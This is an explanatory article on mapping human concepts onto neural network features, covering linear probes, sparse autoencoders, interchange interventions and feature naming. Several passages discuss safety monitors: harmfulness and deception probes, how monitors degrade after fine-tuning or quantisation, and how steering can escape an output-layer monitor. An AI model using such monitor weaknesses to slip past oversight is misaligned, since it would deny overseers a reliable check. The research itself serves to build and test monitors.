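# Mapping human concepts onto neural network features, and checking the map when the model changes

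## What does it mean to map a human concept onto a network?

Concept mapping means linking a property that people can name, such as "this request is harmful" or "this text contains personal data", to a particular place inside a trained neural network, so that a simple calculation there shows whether the property is present. It is part of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute. Most of the work concerns large language models, which predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A concept here is a property that people can state and label examples for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information in a network, including units that people have no word for.

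### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

Most language models are transformers, which stack many layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and the layers work on that list in turn. The list that a network computes at one layer for one token or input is its activation at that layer. An activation is a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has activations with 4,096 entries. The weights stay fixed after training, while the network computes new activations for every input.

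A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens, and another part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each token's vector separately:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream, a channel that every layer reads from and writes to. The channel is crowded because each layer's MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

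A neuron is one entry in the MLP's internal vector. In language models, a neuron usually doesn't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) shows a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

A neuron could respond to more than one property for several reasons. The network may have more properties to represent than it has neurons. Even with enough neurons, the properties may lie at an angle to them. If two properties occupy perpendicular directions and the pair is rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, both neurons respond to both properties, though the directions remain perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues add a third cause, the training objective. For example, a model might have a single on/off neuron and four equally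 common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Because training reduces loss, it favours the neuron that fires on both A and B.

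### Two hypotheses

Directions may be a better unit than single neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation pushes the model's output towards the concept. The best-known early evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

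*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every property a network uses lies along a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the properties it covers. Even word arithmetic is fragile. One set of word vectors scored 75% on a standard analogy test but below 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend asking only about one property, at one location, in one model, on one dataset.

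According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more properties than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of properties can still grow exponentially when a linear readout has to recover each one. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, a reading along one picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because properties that interfere with each other then rarely occur together.

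In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed superposition in tiny networks given five properties to store in two dimensions. When the properties occurred often, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. It is less certain whether large language models do the same. Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence, because they can arise in other ways, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis.

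### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on activations alone, without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

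f = ReLU(E(x − c) + e)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. E is a matrix of learned weights, c and e are learned offsets, and each d is a learned direction of length one. A direction together with its strength is a feature, and the full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a layer of 512 neurons and obtained 4,096 features.

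An example with three features in two dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. Its geometry comes from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). The three directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Both offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder.

| True strengths | Activation x | Encoder before ReLU | Strengths read out | Rebuilt activation |
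|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the encoder reads the feature exactly. When two are active, this encoder misses the weaker one and understates the stronger. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and no decoder could distinguish the result from an input with no active features. The method therefore works only to the extent that features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

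Unlike an SAE, a linear probe starts with a concept chosen in advance. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, record the network's activation x for each, and fit a linear classifier that scores each activation as w·x + b, where w is a learned vector and b is a learned offset. A high score indicates that the concept is present. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough, and running the probe takes one multiplication and one addition per dimension. Probes and SAEs both produce directions in activation space. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that methods which learn concepts from labels and methods which discover them differ only in how they select those directions. This difference matters a good deal in practice because only the probe's direction comes already labelled with a concept.

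The usual measure of a probe is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two harmful requests score 3 and 1 and two harmless ones score 2 and 0, the probe orders three of the four harmful-harmless pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it would stay at 0.75 if every score fell by 2, but an alarm with a threshold of 2.5 would no longer flag the request that had scored 3.

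### The four parts of a concept mapping

A concept mapping is a stated link between a human concept and a place in a network. It has four parts: a concept fixed by labelled examples, a place in the network, a rule for reading the concept at that place, and the model version on which someone checked the link. The closest published counterpart is the list Lee and colleagues require for any claim of linear representation, which consists of model, location, property and dataset. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) built a probe for harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, which illustrates each part.

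The labelled examples come from XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The two groups deliberately share alarming words, as in the safe "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe "How can I kill a person?". The label records whether a well-calibrated model should refuse, so that is what "harmful request" means for this probe. Other examples would have defined a different concept under the same name. When Tsatsos tested XSTest-trained probes on a second benchmark, they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they partly detect the appearance of harm. A probe reading that matches such labels might reflect the model's judgment of the request or merely its plan to refuse, an ambiguity that *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines.

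A small change in how a concept is worded can determine whether it has a linear reading. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes distinguishing "black piece" from "white piece" reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, compared with 99% for "my piece" and "your piece".

Tsatsos's harmfulness probe for Llama-3.1-8B reads the residual stream after one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. He chose the layer by testing all of them on the training prompts. The choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 depending on which prompts he held out, and he used layer 17 where he needed a single one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, also built harmfulness probes but read only the final token, at six fixed depths, so monitors with the same name can use different activations.

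The reading rule first rescales each of the 4,096 coordinates by its average and spread over the training prompts, then computes w·x + b. Turning this score into a decision also requires a threshold. The score depends only on the part of the rescaled activation that lies along w, so changes at right angles to w don't affect it. A good score shows that the concept is readable at that place, but it takes an intervention to establish that the network uses it.

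The version is the base model as Meta released it, before anyone trained it to chat or to reason at length. This is the part people most easily leave out when they talk about "the harmfulness direction", as though all models shared one.

### What the mappings are for

Monitoring is the most common use. A probe reads activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation to a reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that score a model's output for harmful content as it streams to the user. The scores are averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one stray high score does not flag the whole reply. Outside auditors with access to a model's internals can also use probes to look for properties that are not stated in its output. They would rather reuse a working probe on each new release than collect labels and fit it again.

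Researchers can also use a mapping to change a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations as the model runs. In the best-known demonstration, researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model started bringing up the bridge in its replies.

In scientific discovery, the feature instead comes before the name. Elhage, Hume and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. It might find a chemical structure that matters for folding but that nobody yet understands. People could then learn a new concept from the network by mapping the feature.

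### Why a mapping belongs to one version

Models in use change through fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a small correction, the product of two thin matrices A and B, so that the model runs on W + AB. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made a reasoning model out of Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on 800,000 samples curated with its own larger model, R1. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, to save memory, and in its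 basic form involves no further training.

Nothing in these procedures ensures that w keeps pointing the right way. Because layers only read from the residual stream and add to it, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that touches it to compensate. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour would not change. But a probe trained before the rotation would fail. For example, if the concept lay along (1, 0) and a quarter-turn moved it to (0, 1), a probe with w = (1, 0) would no longer detect it. Whether the rotated network still has "the same" representation depends on how one defines sameness, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) sorts versions of the linear representation hypothesis by that choice.

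Real updates are gentler because they start from the old weights. The coordinates are also less arbitrary in practice than the theory suggests, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes to Adam, the standard training algorithm. The damage from an update therefore has to be measured, and the evidence is mixed. Tsatsos found that distillation and chat training turned the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probes' AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. Duan tested probes for four concepts on two chat models and found that quantisation lowered their AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43%.

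Such a drop in performance has two possible explanations, which *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes for safety monitors. The updated model may have lost the distinction, or it may still encode it where the old probe no longer detects it reliably. Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations and recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the distinction had usually survived in those models but its direction had changed.

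## How is a named concept located inside a network?

Researchers search for a concept that already has a name in two main ways. They can look for a direction that separates labelled examples, as linear probes do. Or they can guess what role the concept plays in the network's computation, then swap parts of activations between inputs to see whether the output changes as expected.

### Fitting a direction to labelled examples

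What a probe detects depends a good deal on the examples used to build it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built a deception probe for the chat-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B from 306 true statements. Each statement appears twice as the assistant's reply, once after instructions that call the assistant honest and once after instructions that call it deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words of each reply, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and used only the activations on the remaining words. The two replies in a pair have identical wording, so any difference between their activations must come from the instructions.

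A linear probe scores each rescaled activation as w·x + b. Logistic regression chooses w and b in three steps:

1. Convert each example's score into a probability that the concept is present, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 2 gives 0.88.
2. Compute the loss, which is −ln p for an example with the concept and −ln(1 − p) for one without it. An example with the concept costs 0.13 if it scores 2 and 2.13 if it scores −2.
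3. Add a penalty proportional to the squared length of w, then adjust w and b until the total stops falling.

With 4,096 coordinates per activation and only a few hundred examples, many directions separate the training examples perfectly, and w would keep growing without the penalty. The trained w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups.

A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. One averages the activations with the concept, averages those without it, and subtracts:

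d = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a new activation is d·x. When the examples come in pairs, whatever the two members share cancels in the subtraction.

Bajwa and Poesio compared reading the last token, averaging over all the tokens, and learning a weight for each token. The best method depended on the behaviour.

### Why the two directions can differ

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is the sum of a concept's value (0 when absent, 4 when present) and the value of an unrelated property, such as the text's formality. The second is the formality value alone.

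| Concept | Formality | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| absent | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| absent | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| present | −1 | (3, −1) | 3 | 4 |
| present | 0 | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| present | 1 | (5, 1) | 5 | 4 |

The group means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0). A logistic probe with a very light penalty tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups. Here that direction is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the difference of means. Both directions separate the six examples perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

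The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so it can't detect the concept on its own. The probe still gives it a large weight because subtracting it cancels the formality in the first coordinate. This improves detection when formality varies more. If formality took the values −3, 0 and 3, a formal text without the concept would score 3 along (1, 0), while an informal text with the concept would score only 1. The AUC of the mean difference would drop to 0.89, but (1, −1) would still separate the groups perfectly.

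The probe's weights are used to predict the label, and the mean difference is the average shift in activations when the concept appears. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that multiplying the ideal linear classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the mean difference, up to scale. For the six points in the table, the matrix has rows (4.67, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.67), and it turns (1, −1) into (4, 0).

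The distinction matters when someone adds a direction to the activations. Adding (4, 0) to the neutral example (0, 0) produces (4, 0), an ordinary activation with the concept. Adding (2, −2) raises the probe's score by the same 4 along the probe's own direction, but it changes two properties. The concept is now present, and formality has dropped to −2, lower than in any of the examples.

In real models, the angle between the two directions ranges from negligible to large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.80, or about 37 degrees, for honesty in a Qwen model, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

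### Concept activation vectors

Much of this practice goes back to image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let users define a concept with a small set of pictures, in some experiments just 30 from a search engine. For the concept "striped", for example, they trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on striped pictures from its activations on random ones. They called the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector, or CAV.

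Their next step was to measure whether the concept influences a particular output, such as the network's score for "zebra". The gradient g of that score lists how fast it rises as each coordinate of the activation increases. For one picture, the sensitivity to stripes is

S = g·v

which is positive if a tiny push towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score (testing with concept activation vectors) is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If 90 pictures out of 100 have a positive S, the score is 0.9, however large or small the individual values are.

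Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues refitted each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and accepted a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. Stripes passed this test for the zebra class, as did red for fire engines. The vectors also reflected associations in the example pictures. When the researchers ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first.

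TCAV has the same ambiguity as the two-coordinate example. Suppose the gradient of some output is (1, 3). The sensitivity is +1 along the mean difference (1, 0) but −1.41 along the classifier's unit vector (0.71, −0.71), so the concept appears to raise the output under the first direction and lower it under the second. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) traces such errors to unrelated signals that classifiers use to separate the examples, and proposes CAVs that model only the concept's signal.

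### Swapping parts of activations

A direction may separate examples without affecting the network's output, and TCAV measures only the effect of infinitesimal changes to the activation. An interchange intervention is a more demanding test. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, replace the part of the base activation thought to store a variable with the same part of the source activation, and run the rest of the network. If that part stores the variable, the output should change exactly as it would if only that variable had changed.

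Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It answers every ordinary input correctly, but swapping activations between two inputs shows that h₁ does not store p. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. When p is replaced with its source value, the algorithm computes "1 and 1" and returns "true". Replacing h₁ with its source value changes the network's base activation from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

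Undoing the rotation before the swap gives a different result. The base activation becomes (0, 1) and the source activation becomes (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating this back gives (0.60, 1.28), and the sum of 1.88 produces "true". The network does store p separately, but along a direction that combines both neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might implement and work out what that algorithm would output for many swaps. They then freeze the network's weights and train a rotation by gradient descent until swaps in the rotated coordinates produce those outputs. They measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In the original method, researchers must also guess how many dimensions each variable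 occupies, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this too.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that outputs true when two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. In the first layer, 100% of swaps produced the predicted output under the best rotation, compared with 60% under the best alignment to whole neurons found by brute-force search. A rival hypothesis, that the layer stores the identity of the first object, scored near the 50% expected by chance.

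Their second experiment shows that a label can misdescribe what a subspace represents. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" for "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for "the first word implies the second". But they could then split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace stored the two words and not the relation between them, so labeling it "entailment" would have been wrong. The equality variable in the first experiment did not split this way.

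### When the probe does the work

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task from its labels and rely little on any structure in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, then made a control task in which each distinct word was randomly assigned one of 45 tags and had the same tag wherever it occurred. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

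A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

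*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a control task with random labels isolates what the probe itself learns. If activations encode which word is present, they help the probe learn any labelling of words, including a random one. The paper's own probe scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

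*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this shortcut, the paper shuffles labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes outperform the shuffled version, by an average AUC margin of 0.26 to 0.28.

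Controls also reveal outright failures. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small networks, called probes, to recover an object's typical colour from the activations of six language models. The right colour was among the top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels did as well or better. There are so few colour words that a probe can score this well by listing the common ones.

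A probe can also succeed by detecting vocabulary instead of the concept, for example if harmful requests in the training set contain "bomb" and harmless ones don't. The remedy is to train a classifier on only the wording of the same examples, and to credit the probe only with its improvement over this text-only baseline. (The later discussion of frozen probes covers the size of this improvement for harm probes.) Matched examples also help. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests, honest and deceptive cases contain the same answer word for word, so a classifier given only the answer can't beat chance. A probe on the answer's activations still can, because attention carries information forward from the instructions. The probe may be detecting a trace of those instructions rather than an intention to deceive, so Bajwa and Poesio rely mainly on scenarios unlike the training data.

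### Why the map must be restricted

Interventions can settle such doubts only if the map between activations and variables is simple, though a swap that changes the output shows at least that the activation matters. DAS uses rotations, but the underlying theory doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an arbitrary reversible map can align any network with any algorithm for the same task, under fairly mild assumptions. Every layer must give different inputs different activations and must be able to produce every output. The possible inputs must be countable, the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the network's layers, and the network must solve the task.

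A flexible enough map can work much like a lookup table. If every input produces a unique activation, the map can identify the input from its activation, then change the activation to one that produces the required output. The map itself then contains the algorithm, regardless of what the network does.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. With a non-linear map, untrained models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although their random weights contained no algorithm to find.

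One reply is to allow only linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's own performance as training progressed, whereas a large non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. This gives some support to the restriction, but Sutter and colleagues concede that they can't justify it formally, and a linear map sometimes did better than the model itself. Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder form of the same problem when the map was a rotation. DAS failed on small random networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A linear restriction would also miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly.

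Testing on new inputs is a second safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map failed, as a lookup table would. A DAS claim is therefore much more credible if the map is restricted and tested on unseen inputs, and if the method is also run on a randomly initialised network of the same size.

### Reading and steering come apart

It is tempting to assume that a direction which detects a concept will also control it. The 2026 evidence is against this. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between a probe and the mean difference:

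w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance within the two groups, I is the identity matrix and λ is an adjustable parameter. A large λ gives the mean difference, and a small λ corrects for unrelated variation, as a probe does. The strength of each steering push was set so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best probe was not the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and steering worked better with directions nearer the mean difference.

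Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, with the logistic direction detecting better and the mean difference steering better. The pattern reversed for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They attribute the reversal partly to the data.

Sometimes none of the tested directions steers the model as intended. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these "overthinking" errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. A probe with the easier task of distinguishing them from correct answers reached 81.5%. Liu tested 29 ways of steering on 1,273 questions, and none brought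 a reliable improvement. Steering did change 38% to 56% of answers in the runs that Liu examined more closely, and the same code successfully steered refusals.

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps heavily with directions the model needs for answering. Removing it from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions did not lower it. We can't tell from the data whether the error signal only overlaps with useful computation or is part of it. Reading the signal was still useful. When a related probe chose the 40% of answers to withhold, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points.

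Nadaf found the opposite mismatch. The study steered models with function vectors, each of which is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them. Adding one can make a model perform the task with no examples. Nadaf then used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate activations, to see whether the correct answer was already readable there. In 10 of 72 task-model pairs, steering worked but the logit lens failed, and the reverse happened in only 3. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a vector for naming a country's capital produced 88% accuracy, but the right capital appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time.

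A stronger decoder partly closes this gap. A small non-linear network, checked against shuffled labels, recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. The vector carries an instruction such as "name the capital", but Nadaf used the decoders to look for the answer, "Paris", in unsteered activations. Failing to find the answer therefore doesn't prove that the instruction is unreadable. Even after steering, though, the lens could barely read the capitals in Llama, so a monitor that relies on the output layer could miss an intervention that controls what the model says.

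The reading rule and the steering direction in a concept mapping therefore need separate tests, even when both come from the same labelled examples. A monitor's high AUC in reading the concept is no evidence that adding w will change the model's behaviour, or vice versa.

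## How are features found without labels given names?

Because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, nobody knows at first what any of them detects. Researchers name a feature by comparing its activity with data people have already labelled, or by having a language model describe the inputs that activate it. Either way, the name is a hypothesis about when the feature is active, and researchers can test it on new inputs.

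### Overlap with labelled image regions

Researchers were naming the parts of image classifiers well before SAEs. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for names for single units in convolutional networks. Such a unit computes a grid of values for each picture, one per location, so its activity has a position as well as a strength. They compared these positions with Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and materials to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels outline the exact pixels where a concept appears. The method has three steps:

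1. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the collection.
2. Enlarge the unit's grid to the size of the picture and mark every pixel above that value.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both.

This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both, the IoU is 400/3,600, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues named a unit after its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. In the lamp example, an overlap of 154 pixels would be enough, so about 85% of the pixels the unit marks could lie outside any lamp.

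*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this cut-off is surprisingly low and that nobody has justified it. Bau and colleagues had found that other cut-offs changed the number of named units but not the ranking of networks. That supports using the score to compare networks, but it doesn't make the name of any one unit more reliable. Bau and colleagues also asked human raters to check the names, using only units that people could describe consistently. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the method's names, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, because Broden's colours and textures fitted few of the units there, and the method can't give a good name to a unit that detects something outside the label set.

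Another of their experiments shows how changing a network can affect the names given to its units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer. Like the rotation of the residual stream described earlier, this loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80% because the names depended on the particular axes.

Later versions allow more complex names. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, search for logical formulas such as "(cat AND white) OR dog" and use a segmentation model to outline any concept the user types in. Even formulas with up to three concepts overlapped only loosely with the strongest activations of units in a scene classifier. The average IoU was 0.079, slightly above the 0.070 obtained with human outlines.

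### Descriptions written by a language model

Text has no pixels to outline, and nobody has labelled it for every concept a language model might use. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the usual solution to a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described every neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL. Researchers now apply the same procedure to SAE features:

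1. Run a large body of text through the model and record the feature's strength on every token.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some passages that activate the feature, and have it write a short description, such as "legal clauses".
3. Give the description to a scorer, usually another language model, and have it predict where the feature is active in new passages.

In *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, the explainer received 20 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, ten that activated it and ten chosen at random. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that descriptions scored significantly better when the explainer received passages from the whole range of activation strengths instead of only the strongest.

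There are three common ways to score the predictions. In simulation, the scorer predicts a strength for each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. In detection, it predicts only whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether one highlighted token does. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that simulation takes a lot of compute and needs a fairly capable scorer, while the yes/no tasks are simple enough for people to do too. In the OpenAI project, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached a simulation score of 0.8. As a baseline for the yes/no tasks, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that features from an untrained SAE with random weights scored 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing, little better than guessing.

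A wrong name can still get a high score. Suppose a feature is active only on passages about Paris, and the explainer describes it as "cities". The scorer sees ten passages about Paris and ten random ones, one of which happens to mention Chicago. It predicts that the feature is active on eleven passages and gets 19 out of 20 right. If the ten random passages were about other cities instead, it would predict that the feature is active on all 20 and get only ten right. Feldhus and Kopf note that language models tend to write overly broad descriptions, so this kind of error is common. A fair test therefore needs near misses, such as the passages about other cities, as well as random text.

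A low score is ambiguous too, because the description, the scorer or the feature itself may be at fault. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore proposes tests that don't use a description. In intruder detection, a judge sees several passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and tries to pick out the odd one. If the judge can't, the feature may have no single meaning to describe.

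All of these scores concern what activates a feature. As with probes, showing what the feature does to the output requires an intervention, so Feldhus and Kopf recommend strengthening or removing the feature and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. They also warn that a feature may represent different things at low and high strengths, which a yes/no score would miss.

### Counting matches with curated annotations

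In some fields, experts have already annotated large amounts of data, so researchers can score a name without using a language model. Simon and Zou (2024) did this in *InterPLM* for ESM-2, a language model whose tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They trained SAEs on the smallest ESM-2, whose activations have 320 entries each, and obtained 10,240 features per layer. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database.

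Precision is the share of a feature's activity that falls on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept on which the feature is active. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are. Results depend heavily on what one counts. Suppose curators have marked ten domains (functional stretches of a protein), each 200 amino acids long. A feature is active on two amino acids in each of nine domains and on six amino acids outside the domains.

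| | Recall counted by amino acid | Recall counted by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 18/24 = 0.75 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| Recall | 18/2,000 = 0.009 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

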